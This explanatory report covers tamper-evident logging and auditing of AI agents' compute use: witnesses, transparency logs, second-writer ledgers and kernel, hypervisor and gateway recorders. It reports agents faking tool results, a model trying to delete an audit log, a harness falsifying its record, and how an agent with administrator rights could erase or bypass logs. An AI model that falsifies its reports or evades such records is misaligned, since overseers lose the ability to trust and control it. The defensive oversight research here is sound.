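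A group of witnesses can also rule out a split view. Suppose a log has 15 witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint only if at least 10 have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, because no valid proof can connect the second version to the first. If readers require q signatures out of n, the overlap is at least 2q − n. Requiring only 8 of 15 guarantees an overlap of just one, so a single dishonest witness could be enough to support a split view. Requiring all 15 would give the strongest guarantee, but one broken machine would stop readers from accepting new checkpoints.

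The arithmetic holds only if the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 special-purpose witness devices. It also says that all of them rely on the reputation of one team, TrustFabric, and that the network needs more such organisations. For a compute log, 15 devices that depend on one supplier's software provide less assurance than three run by, say, a regulator, a rival company and a university.

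Witnesses see only the log's size and root, so an operator can use them without revealing what it is training. Their main limitation is that they cannot check whether the entries are true, for example whether job 70562 used 64 chips. Somebody else, usually called a monitor, has to read the entries and compare them with what they know. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, likens a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody has ever restored. While adding such a log to a directory of encryption keys, he found that his first version let the server hide recent entries from monitors by giving them an old checkpoint. He fixed this with about 15 lines of code that check the time on the witnesses' signatures.

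Certificate Transparency is the model with the longest record in practice. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, an impostor can obtain a certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public, append-only logs, where site owners can look for ones they never requested. According to a draft specification by Laurie, anyone can detect a log that shows different contents to different people by comparing tree roots and consistency proofs. The log also gives each submitter a signed promise to include the certificate, which is evidence against the log if the certificate never appears. According to Zhang, the system now protects billions of certificates.

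Valsorda considers newer logs a better guide than Certificate Transparency. Browsers generally accept the signed promise, which is useful only if someone later checks whether the log kept it, whereas the software that downloads packages for the Go programming language checks an inclusion proof for each one. It seems sensible for a compute log to follow Go's example. A cloud customer could insist on an inclusion proof before paying for a job, and an operator could have its scheduler release chips to an agent only after receiving one.

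Certificate Transparency works because every site owner has a reason to look for false entries and can recognise them at once. Cloud customers are in a similar position for their own jobs. The model carries over less well when an operator runs jobs for itself, because no outsider would naturally know that an entry is wrong, let alone that one is missing.

Operators can also act as witnesses for one another. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two logging machines can exchange their latest chain values and record them in their own logs, so that neither machine's earlier entries can be rewritten without contradicting the other's log. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extended this idea to services that distrust each other. It could suit rival AI companies, which have little reason to cover for each other and already run the necessary machines.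 If the companies colluded, though, the exchanged values would be worthless as evidence, so a regulator would probably want at least one witness from outside the industry.

Compute records may have to remain convincing for many years, and the signature scheme protecting them may be broken in that time. Someone who could forge signatures under an old scheme could produce a false checkpoint and claim that it dated from years earlier. A verifier who had kept the original checkpoint would recognize the forgery, but might struggle to convince anyone else. Some witness operators are already preparing for this. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists public keys for its witnesses in ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, alongside keys in the conventional Ed25519 scheme.

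### The Agent Flight Recorder tests

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests how much each of these layers contributes to a log of an AI agent's actions. The recorder intercepts every tool call and writes an entry with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had drawn on, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning. A hash is useful only if the same data always produce the same bytes, so the recorder writes each entry in a strict binary format instead of the more common JSON, which can represent the same data in several ways.

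The entries form a hash chain. After every 100 entries, the recorder also builds a Merkle tree over the batch and links its root, M_t, to the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))

It then publishes R_t, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain. This step is called anchoring, and R_t serves as the checkpoint.

For the main test, the researchers generated a synthetic log of 10,000 events and tampered with it by editing an entry, deleting one, swapping two, or forking the log (creating a second version with the same beginning). They tried each kind of tampering at ten positions, including the last two entries, and repeated this as they added one layer at a time.

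| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No version raised a false alarm. The 90% figures mean that the hash chain detected the change at nine of the ten positions. It missed the change to the final entry because no later entry's hash could expose it. The figures understate how well the chain detects edits at random positions, of which it would miss only about one in 10,000. But an intruder who has just done something forbidden will often want to change the last entry, because that is where the act is recorded.

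The Merkle layer closed this gap because the recorder had already fixed the hash of every entry in the batch. The log's 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the final entry was in a finished batch. Had the log stopped at 10,050, only the hash chain would have protected the last 50 entries. The 100% figure also assumes that the intruder cannot replace the stored batch hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting that a log was cut short after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

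The result for forks is the most informative. Without anchoring, both versions of a forked log passed every check at all ten positions, however many hashes they contained. With anchoring, the researchers compared the second version with the published roots, and each forked batch produced a different root. This was expected, since two different batches should never have the same hash, so the test confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't measure how well the recorder would handle an operator that delays its anchors. The researchers list delayed anchoring as an open weakness that an outside party would have to watch for.

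The protection adds little delay. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with all layers, against 20 for a plain JSON log, so the protection itself adds about 27 microseconds rather than the paper's headline figure of 48. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing a signed blockchain transaction, which a production system could do in the background. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent and found the same pattern, with about 14 microseconds of extra delay. That is a small sample, but tool calls typically take far longer than this and computing jobs may run for hours, so the delay would still be small by comparison even if the measurements were far off.

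### Public blockchains and ordinary witnesses

Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain, whereas Certificate Transparency and Go use designated logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option that does not require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. Both sides must accept the signing key for a signed checkpoint, the authority for a timestamp, or the operator for a transparency log. Anyone can read a public blockchain, and the root remains there even if the operator goes out of business. Two companies whose agents have dealt with each other without any prior arrangement could use it to settle a dispute.

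Their experiment does not test this argument, because it compares only five versions of their own design. They leave a comparison with timestamps and other alternatives to future work. The finding that only anchoring exposed a fork therefore supports publishing the root somewhere, and it would apply equally to a root that witnesses had countersigned.

A reader also has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the operator, which the operator announces outside the blockchain. If the operator ran a second recorder under an account the reader didn't know about, the blockchain would hold two internally consistent histories with nothing to connect them. A verifier can't learn anything about the jobs from the root. To check an entry, the verifier needs the entry and its proof from the operator or from someone else who has kept a copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend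 a separate agreement on storage and disclosure.

A witness is supposed to check the consistency proof before it signs, so a log whose history has been rewritten should not get a signature, though a witness may fail to do its job. The recorder's blockchain program only stores the root and a pointer to the previous one. Anyone can check later that the sequence is consistent, but nobody is required to. The researchers suggest that recorders could put up a deposit, which a third party would win by proving fraud.

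Cost depends heavily on the blockchain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the researchers estimate $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a secondary network that bundles transactions before settling them there. At those rates, anchoring a compute log once a minute would cost about $3.6 million a year on the main network and about $1,200 on a secondary one. The estimates assume particular fees and an Ethereum price of $2,500, so actual costs may differ widely at any given time. Many secondary networks also rely on a single company to order transactions, which brings back some of the dependence that the blockchain was supposed to remove. If that company refuses users' transactions, they can bypass it by going directly to the main network.

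Most compute audits would probably do better with ordinary witnesses. A regulator and an operator know each other in advance and can name the witnesses in a licence. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler in such relationships. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an operator that only wants to check its own agents. States that distrust each other are a harder case, but they could each run a witness and accept only checkpoints that both had signed. Either state could then delay the log by refusing to sign, so a treaty would need to specify what happens when a signature is late.

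## Why can an intact log still leave things out?

Hash chains, checkpoints and witnesses protect entries already in the log. An event that was never logged leaves no hash to compare, so every check still passes. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of Agent Flight Recorder, which protects the events it records but does not guarantee that all events reach it.

Records can go missing by accident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, that reportedly let users open and summarise files without creating an audit log entry. Microsoft reportedly fixed the flaw on August 17, 2025, but chose not to notify customers, who could not have found the gap by reading the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a different fault in a shared log. When two programs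 wrote to the log at once, it silently lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight programs it lost 31.32%. A hash chain computed over the surviving entries would still verify, so it would not reveal the loss. Those rates apply to one system, but any operator whose agents all write to the same file should check for this problem.

### Two histories behind one log

Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem is not specific to any one design. In their model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records.

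A verifier applies a rule to the records and reaches one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had already used the "undecidable" verdict for single actions. If a log omits a field that a policy depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the action complied, however many other events the log contains.

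Suppose an operator claims that every job its agent ran in November had a valid grant. The table shows two possible histories of that month.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that ran | A and B, both with grants | A and B with grants, C without one |
| Jobs in the agent's log | A and B | A and B |
| Hash chain and signatures | Valid | Valid |
| The operator's claim | True | False |

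A verifier who has only the agent's log receives the same file in both cases, so they must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This is the paper's lemma. The same reasoning applies to the simpler claim that the log lists every job, which is true in the first history and false in the second.

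A corollary extends the result to any case where, whatever happened, the audited party could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record. In such cases, no sound rule can ever return "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, there is another possible history that adds one forbidden action, which the audited party leaves out of its log. The verifier's records are the same in both histories, but the claim is false in the second, so the lemma applies again.

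Signatures and hash chains can't reveal an omitted job, because the omission affects neither. An independent checkpoint can't reveal it either if it covers only the entries the audited party submitted. A regulator who holds the root for jobs A and B would find that it matches whether or not job C also ran. The log also puts no upper limit on the missing compute, since job C could be a ten-minute test or a month-long training run.

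Soundness is a strict standard because a sound rule can never be wrong. Financial auditors accept some risk of error, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). A verifier could still have good reasons to believe a log is complete, but those reasons have to come from outside the log. Checking a random sample of entries, for example, tests only jobs that were logged.

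Auditors have long treated completeness as a separate question. According to a summary by ACCA, an accountancy body, the international standard ISA 315 lists it separately from occurrence, which is whether the recorded events happened. Zhao and colleagues explain that auditors test completeness by starting with independent evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, and tracing it into the books. There is usually no such evidence to check an agent's log against.

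### Why one exception is enough

The operator's claim that every job was authorised takes far less evidence to refute than to support. Suppose an independent gateway records job C, and the authorisation server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant for it. Those two records are enough to prove the claim false. To support the claim, the verifier would need records that would have revealed any unauthorised job, and would then have to match every job to a grant.

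Even refuting a claim can require a complete log. If the authorisation server had lost an hour of its log, the grant for job C might have been in that hour. Zhao and colleagues include such a loss in their constructed email case, where they return "undecidable" for the affected email and report the lost log as a separate fault. The claim that a log lists every job is easier to refute, because one authenticated job missing from the log is enough, whether or not that job had a grant.

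The independent record also has to identify who acted. In the same case, a signed agent log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on that email is again "undecidable". A compute log could have the same problem if an agent submitted jobs under its user's name. The scheduler would show an extra job for k.lind, and nobody could tell whether she or her agent had started it.

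The model assumes that log entries are never invented, which is too generous for compute. An operator might well invent a job to account for busy chips, and the ExploitGym agents faked tool results. Allowing for invented entries does not make the log more conclusive, because it only adds to the histories that could lie behind the same records. But because entries can be invented, a verifier should take an exception from an independent record instead of the audited party's own entry.

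*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a similar limit in distributed computing. In its system, each computer keeps a tamper-evident record of its messages, and the other computers check that record. The system can detect only faults that affect a correctly behaving computer. For example, if one computer takes more of a shared resource than the rules allow, and the computer that supplied the resource does not report it, a third computer cannot expose either of them. A cloud provider and a customer who both wanted to hide a training run would be in much the same position.

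In PeerReview, a computer that does not answer a message becomes "suspected", which is weaker than "exposed", and the suspicion is lifted once it answers. Until then, the other computers can refuse to interact with it. A regulator could treat an undecidable claim the same way, by suspending a permission until the operator produces the missing record.

### A false record that verified

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks to test how far real agent records fall short, and found none in which anything besides the harness writes the records. A language model read each framework's source code three times for each property and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the work and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. It gave the remaining framework partial credit where the first model gave none, but it too found no record that an outsider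 could check without trusting the software.

The audit has weaknesses. Two people rechecked 33 of the model's verdicts, none of them on this property, and agreed on 26, just below the 80% that the researchers had set in advance. In a separate blind check, people agreed with the first model on the one disputed verdict about this property. The researchers also needed public source code, so they excluded products such as Claude Code. The main finding still seems fairly secure, because both models reached it separately and an independent record would be hard to overlook in the code.

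The researchers then gave one harness, a coding tool called aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a false statement from the model that the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, which was predictable because the harness computed each hash from whatever it wrote. A vendor that advertises tamper-proof logs and keeps the only record could therefore give a buyer a false log that still verifies.

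Gaps also appeared in records that nobody had altered. SWE-agent, the widely used harness that discarded some of the model's replies, lost 37 of GPT-5.5's 412 tool calls (9%), across 19 of the model's 28 runs. Most of the lost calls came from replies that contained several calls at once or used an option that the harness does not accept. The missing entries hid what the model had tried to do and the compute used to produce those replies, but they hid no work on the computer, because SWE-agent did not carry out these calls.

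### How often readers noticed

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers notice when something is wrong with a record, as a verifier might hope if the harness is the only writer. They took 115 records from coding tasks and removed, changed or invented one item in a copy of each. Readers saw the original and the copy in separate sessions. Twenty people also took part, with three assigned to each copy and the majority deciding.

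| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Copies with an omission called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| People | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Gemini has the highest detection rate mainly because it readily flags any record, altered or clean. In a batch of 1,000 records with 10 altered, it would flag eight or nine of the altered ones and more than 400 clean ones. Claude would flag about five altered records and about 50 clean ones. DeepSeek was hardly more likely to flag a record with an omission than a clean one.

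The researchers had refined the alterations until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could not identify the altered one significantly more often than chance. The rates therefore apply to careful changes. DeepSeek did slightly better than chance on the same test, at 61%, so the alterations were not completely undetectable.

The 28 falsified aider runs, 14 with a missing reply and 14 with an invented statement, gave a clearer result on omissions. When asked whether each record was a faithful account, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest records. Claude flagged the invented statement in all 14 records that contained it, while DeepSeek rejected 11 of them, the same number as among the honest records. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented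 statement as the agent's own report all 14 times. A reader who isn't looking for tampering may therefore repeat a false entry that they would have questioned if asked whether the record was faithful.

Newer models would probably catch more of the changes that leave inconsistencies. But for the reason Zhao and colleagues give, no reader can detect an omission that leaves exactly the record an honest run would have produced.

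The models reading the logs also overestimated the strength of their evidence. They overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words. That is a reason not to let a model decide which parts of a log to trust.

### A second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a recorder outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same events. They place the recorder at two points that the harness must use to get anything done. It logs every request and reply between the harness and the model, and every process that starts and every file that changes on the computer the agent works on. This ledger has its own hash chain and a public timestamp. Another small program copies the harness's record as it grows, which exposes any later edit.

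A program then compares the two accounts in both directions. Suppose the harness's record lists jobs A, B and D, while the ledger lists A, B and C. The program looks for each ledger entry in the record and finds that C is missing, which is an omission. It also looks for each record entry in the ledger and finds no match for D, which is a fabrication. This second check also catches a rewritten entry, because the new wording has no match in the ledger. Checking in only one direction would miss either C or D.

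The comparison is mechanical and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what looks suspicious. It needs one short rule per record format to divide the file into items. It also needs a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as error messages, and these exemptions turned out to matter a great deal.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
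|---|---|---|
| Harness falsifies its record while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records on which the researchers developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New records in five formats, from runs driven by DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| Runs of three harnesses driven by GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs of two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

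The third row's figure of one false alarm is too optimistic for a first encounter with an unfamiliar format. The program reported 109 of 115 alterations in records it had not seen before, but the researchers wrote part of the exemption list after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the program would have flagged 37 clean records, nearly a third. Most of these false alarms had one harmless cause, a final tool output that the harness recorded but never sent back to the model. An auditor would need to know about such quirks before starting.

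The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence because the researchers published every rule and exemption to their repository before the first run. The program reported all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It flagged none of the 84 clean records as containing something false. It reported missing items in 15 of them, all tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. Four other SWE-agent runs had also lost calls, but the program did not report them under the thresholds set beforehand. With zero false alarms in 84 records, the true rate could still be 3 or 4%, and perhaps higher because the runs repeated the same fourteen tasks.

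A rule loose enough to accept almost anything would never raise a false alarm, so the researchers also compared clean records with the ledger from a different task. The program flagged all 199 mismatched pairs, so it had passed the clean records because they matched their own ledgers.

In the last row, 5 of the 52 detections depend on a correction, because the preregistered scoring script could not properly read one harness's database. Without the correction, the total would be 47 of 56. The researchers report both readings for that harness.

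They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that the program would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text. In the other 35, it exploited one gap in the rules and succeeded every time. A stricter version of the check, repaired after this first round, stopped all 50 attempts in the second. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original had flagged none. Two rounds against one model is a modest test, so the check may well have further gaps.

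The researchers showed that recording at both points was necessary by making a harness misreport a failed test to the model as well as in its own record. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result, but the second writer, on the computer, had logged the test's exit code, a number that signals whether a program succeeded or failed. The exit code exposed the false report in all 11 runs where the harness misreported a failure, and it raised no alarm in 14 runs where the harness reported accurately. An agent's compute log would also need records from both points, because a model's request to start a job is not evidence that the job ran.

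### Who keeps the second record

The ledger is useful only if the harness cannot write to it or bypass it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the harness a single network exit, through the recorder, and no other outside connection succeeded. They also assumed that the operator was honest. A dishonest operator could defeat the comparison by rewriting the ledger to agree with the harness's record.

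The model provider's own copies can guard against this. Dai and colleagues retrieved the copies of all 708 model calls in those 84 runs. Each matched the ledger byte for byte, and the program reached the same findings from either source. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls (73%), all of which matched. A verifier relying on such copies should confirm in advance that the provider keeps every one, and find out for how long.

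This check suits an operator that rents its model from another company. A company that runs its own model on its own chips has no outside provider, and such companies are the most likely to carry out a very large training run. Provider copies also cover only calls to the model, so they would contain an agent's request for 64 chips, but not how long the chips ran or what they did.

The tests were also small, covering five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, all run by one operator. The recorder does not check the instructions that a harness writes for the model. It records only the exit code of a process, not everything the process produced, and it cannot record work on a machine where it isn't installed. When the ExploitGym agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, a second writer inside OpenAI's test environment could have recorded the outgoing traffic, but not the work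 done on those servers.

The party that receives an agent's request could keep that record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt for the call and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. The agent and its operator hold none of the signing keys, so they cannot forge a receipt. A cloud provider could also issue a receipt for each job. But services have little reason to take part, and Figuera says none does yet.

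A log of valid receipts can still be incomplete. If an agent calls no participating service, the log is empty, and its owner cannot tell whether the agent was idle or working somewhere else. The party that stores the receipts could also return ten when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests three safeguards: requiring a signed statement that the answer is exhaustive, downloading the whole log, or sending each receipt to several independent logs. For a compute audit, downloading everything is probably simplest, because even a busy cluster runs far fewer jobs than a website gets page views.

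Numbering log entries makes some omissions visible. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which recorders that the agents don't control assign a number to every model call, tool call, message between agents, write to memory and delegated task. If the entries for one channel run 41, 42, 44, a verifier knows that 43 is missing. The recorder has to assign the numbers, because an agent that numbered its own entries could omit an event and give its number to the next one. A gap appears only when the next entry arrives, so the loss of the latest entries can go unnoticed for a while.

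An investigator cannot use numbering to detect activity on a channel that has no recorder. Sardianos and colleagues have published a design but no test results, but one of their ideas would take little work to adopt. Before the system starts, the operator signs and publishes a list of the channels that have recorders and the known ones that do not. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that disappeared from evidence that nobody collected. For compute, the list would name every cluster, cloud account and test machine that an agent or team can reach, and who keeps the second record for each.

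## Where should the log be kept so that the AI cannot reach it?

A second log writer is useful only if the agent cannot tamper with it. An agent with administrator rights on its own machine can edit any file there, stop the logging program, or change the kernel, the core of the operating system. The operator may have granted these rights so the agent could install software, or the agent may have gained them by exploiting a flaw.

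Most research on protecting logs deals with tampering with entries that have already been recorded. *Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, aims only to stop an intruder who gains administrator rights from deleting, inserting or changing entries that the machine logged earlier. Like Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, it doesn't protect entries logged after the intruder gains those rights. If an agent has administrator rights from the start, none of its machine's entries are protected. Moving them to a safe server would preserve them but wouldn't ensure that they are true, so the operator also needs a record that another machine creates.

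### The path of one entry

Suppose the agent runs a command that asks the scheduler for the 64 chips in job 70562. To start the command, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel's audit component creates an entry with the time, the user, the program and its arguments. The agent needs administrator rights to interfere at this stage. With them, it can switch the component off or change what it records, and nothing later on the path can recover an entry the kernel never created.

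A log entry waits in a memory buffer until the logging program sends it on. Mishra and Sekar call the time before it reaches secure storage the tamper window. An agent that gains administrator rights during this window can delete the entries that show how it did so. Earlier research found that entries stay in the buffer for a few hundred milliseconds, and a busy server can have hundreds of thousands of them waiting. A faster logger called eAudit had a window of about 100 milliseconds on busy machines, but Mishra and Sekar found that it could grow to several seconds on quiet ones, where buffers emptied slowly. An agent waiting for a long training run on another machine could well be working on a quiet one. Mishra and Sekar also tested published exploits for three recent Linux flaws, and all of them finished within 15 milliseconds.

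The entry travels from the buffer over the network to a log server. An agent with administrator rights can cut or delay this connection, but it cannot change entries that have already arrived. Ordinary faults can also interrupt the connection. Even if the interruption lasts less than a second, entries pile up on the machine and stay exposed until the connection returns.

The people who run the log server can tamper with the entries stored on it, as can anyone who breaks in. Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) warn in *CUSTOS* that a central server is a single point of failure. Witnessed checkpoints would expose a rewritten log, but restoring lost entries requires a full copy elsewhere.

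### Waiting for confirmation or sending in batches

The safest approach is to delay each event until the log store confirms that it has the entry. This is slow because every message has a fixed overhead, however short it is. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) found that sending one 512-byte block over a USB 3.0 connection took 90 microseconds, while sending 2,000 blocks together took 4.4 milliseconds. Sending the 2,000 blocks one at a time would take about 180 milliseconds, roughly 41 times as long.

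Their system, HardLog, waits only for the events that matter most. It stores entries on a separate device attached to the machine. Eleven kinds of system call, mostly those that start programs or change permissions, cannot proceed until the device has confirmed their entries and everything else in the buffer. Another 33 kinds proceed at once, and their entries follow within a maximum delay:

maximum delay = 2t + c

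Here t is the time it takes to send a full buffer, and c is a small allowance for interrupting other work. The time t is doubled because an entry that arrives just after a transfer has begun must wait for that transfer and then for its own. A 1-megabyte buffer takes about 6 milliseconds to send, so the delay should be a little over 12 milliseconds. In tests it stayed below 15 milliseconds. A larger buffer makes the machine faster but leaves more entries exposed, and with a 10-megabyte buffer the delay reached 83 milliseconds.

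*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes OmniLog, which places a small monitor beneath the operating system. OmniLog avoids most of this trade-off because each system call waits only until the monitor has copied its log entry into memory that the operating system cannot reach. The monitor writes the entries to disk later, and it intercepts any attempt to restart or shut down the machine so that it can save them first.

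This is fast enough to log every system call, which most loggers do not do. Gandhi and colleagues compared seven common sets of logging rules with 164 published exploits. Even the best set covered only 15.4% of an exploit's system calls on average. When they made Linux's standard logger record every call, the overhead on one data-storage program reached 261%.

The choice is easier for a compute log because jobs start far less often than system calls. A scheduler that waited one second for confirmation before releasing the chips for a 12-hour job would add about 0.002% to the job's length. It seems sensible to wait for confirmation of every job and every change of permissions, and to batch only the more detailed entries.

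### Measured costs

Two other systems make tampering detectable but don't prevent it. Custos hashes each entry inside secure hardware on the machine, then signs the hashes when another machine audits it. Nitro (unrelated to Amazon's cloud technology of the same name) computes authentication codes inside the Linux kernel and changes the key after every entry. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built it with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel without rebuilding it (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025). Mishra and Sekar's WinSeal also uses eBPF but sends entries to a remote server as quickly as it can.

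| System | Where entries go | How long someone could delete them | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custos | Local log, with copies on other machines after each audit | Until the next audit | 2–7% on top of ordinary logging |
| HardLog | Separate append-only device | Not at all for 11 kinds of call, up to 15 ms for the rest | 6.3% compared with no logging |
| OmniLog | Protected memory, then protected disk | Not at all | 3.2% on an Arm machine and 3.6% on an x86 machine |
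| WinSeal | Remote server | Usually 0.7–5 ms | 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection |
| Nitro | Local log with encrypted authentication codes | Until someone copies the log elsewhere | 2 to 10 times lower than earlier loggers on everyday programs |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different programs and Custos was measured against a different baseline. WinSeal's figures come from programs that make unusually many system calls on every processor core, while HardLog and OmniLog were tested on programs such as web servers and databases. A training job does most of its work on accelerators, so logging its system calls would probably slow it less than it slowed the test programs. These are also research systems. HardLog's prototype device cost $120, and the code that Ahmad and colleagues published has been read-only since August 2025.

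Speed also affects completeness, since an overloaded logger drops entries. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost at most 2.2% of its log data, while an earlier system, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98%. Even a 2% loss could include the entry an auditor needs. WinSeal derives each entry's key from its sequence number, so a verifier can still check the entries that follow a lost one. A variant of Nitro called Nitro-R saves space by dropping repeated events, so it would be a poor choice for counting how often an agent did something. For critical infrastructure, Zhao and colleagues recommend the version of Nitro that keeps repeated events.

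### Five places for a recorder

The table assumes an agent with administrator rights on its own machine but no credentials anywhere else.

| Recorder | Compute activity it can record | What it misses | Can the agent interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process or harness | Tool calls and the model's stated reasons for them | Work started by another route | Yes |
| Operating-system kernel | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The task a program served, most of the detail of work on accelerators, and work on other machines | Yes |
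| Hypervisor | When each virtual machine ran and which chips it had | The purpose of the work and, usually, the calculations on those chips | Only by breaking out of its virtual machine |
| Gateway on another machine | Requests sent through it, who made them and whether it allowed them | Requests by other routes, and often whether the work ran | Only by breaking into the gateway |
| Cluster scheduler | Chips assigned, start and end times, and the account charged | What ran on the assigned chips, and any chips it does not manage | Only by breaking into the scheduler, though it can mislabel its jobs |

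The kernel's record is detailed but hard to interpret. As Zhang points out, it can show that a program opened a file, but not which of the agent's tasks required it. It also reveals little about computation, because programs typically send much of their work to an accelerator through shared memory, without a system call for each calculation.

A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines. It sits beneath their operating systems, so an agent can have every right inside its virtual machine without controlling the hypervisor. However, the hypervisor must record what it observes directly, rather than rely on entries from the operating system above it. OmniLog can run in a hypervisor, but that operating system still creates the entries, and Gandhi and colleagues regard any entry made after an intruder takes over the operating system as worthless. The hypervisor can reliably record that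 a virtual machine had eight accelerators from 08:00 to 20:00, but it can record little about what they computed if the virtual machine controls them directly, as is common for speed.

The scheduler is the best source for chip-hours because it assigns the chips. An agent with administrator rights on one of the cluster's machines may still be able to alter the figures that software on that machine reports to the scheduler, such as energy use. The scheduler's record of which chips it assigned and when is harder for the agent to reach.

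For most operators, keeping logs at both the scheduler and a gateway works well. The scheduler records how much compute a job received, and the gateway records who asked for it and under what permission. The kernel's log can help investigators reconstruct what happened, as long as they don't rely on it to clear an agent that could have edited it. The *Hearsay* ledger similarly combined two recording points because neither was enough alone.

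### aiAuthZ and PunkGo

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for AI agents that runs on a machine where the agents have no credentials. Each message from a user carries an authentication code, a time stamp and a random number that the gateway accepts only once. To call a tool, an agent's software sends the gateway the call and the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway checks the user's role, the call's arguments and the rate limit. It adds its decision to a hash-chained log and then allows or denies the call.

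In the sample job, this log would tie the request for 64 chips to a verified message from k.lind. That is better evidence than a note that somebody clicked "confirm", but it would not show that her message asked for 64 chips. A malicious instruction in a document could lead the agent to make the request while she was the active user, and then only her account's limits would constrain it.

The design assumes that the gateway and its keys are secure and that the agent cannot bypass the gateway. The second assumption failed in tests with two agent runtimes whose built-in tools were still enabled, because the model took the sensitive action through those tools without going through the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and other secrets only on the gateway, which adds them to a call after approving it. If only the gateway held the credential for the scheduler, an agent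 with administrator rights on its own machine still could not submit a job without the gateway's approval.

By default, the gateway only returns a verdict and does not run the call, so its log can show that an agent had permission to start a job but not that the job ran. In a live test, a model attempted four dangerous calls, including one to delete the audit log, and the gateway denied all four. This confirms that the software works, but any forbidden call should be stopped if it goes through the gateway. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, and putting the gateway on a separate machine would add network delay. aiAuthZ is better suited to checking agents than to checking their operator. The gateway also holds each user's key, so Kodathala accepts that the log would not convince an outsider who distrusts the operator.

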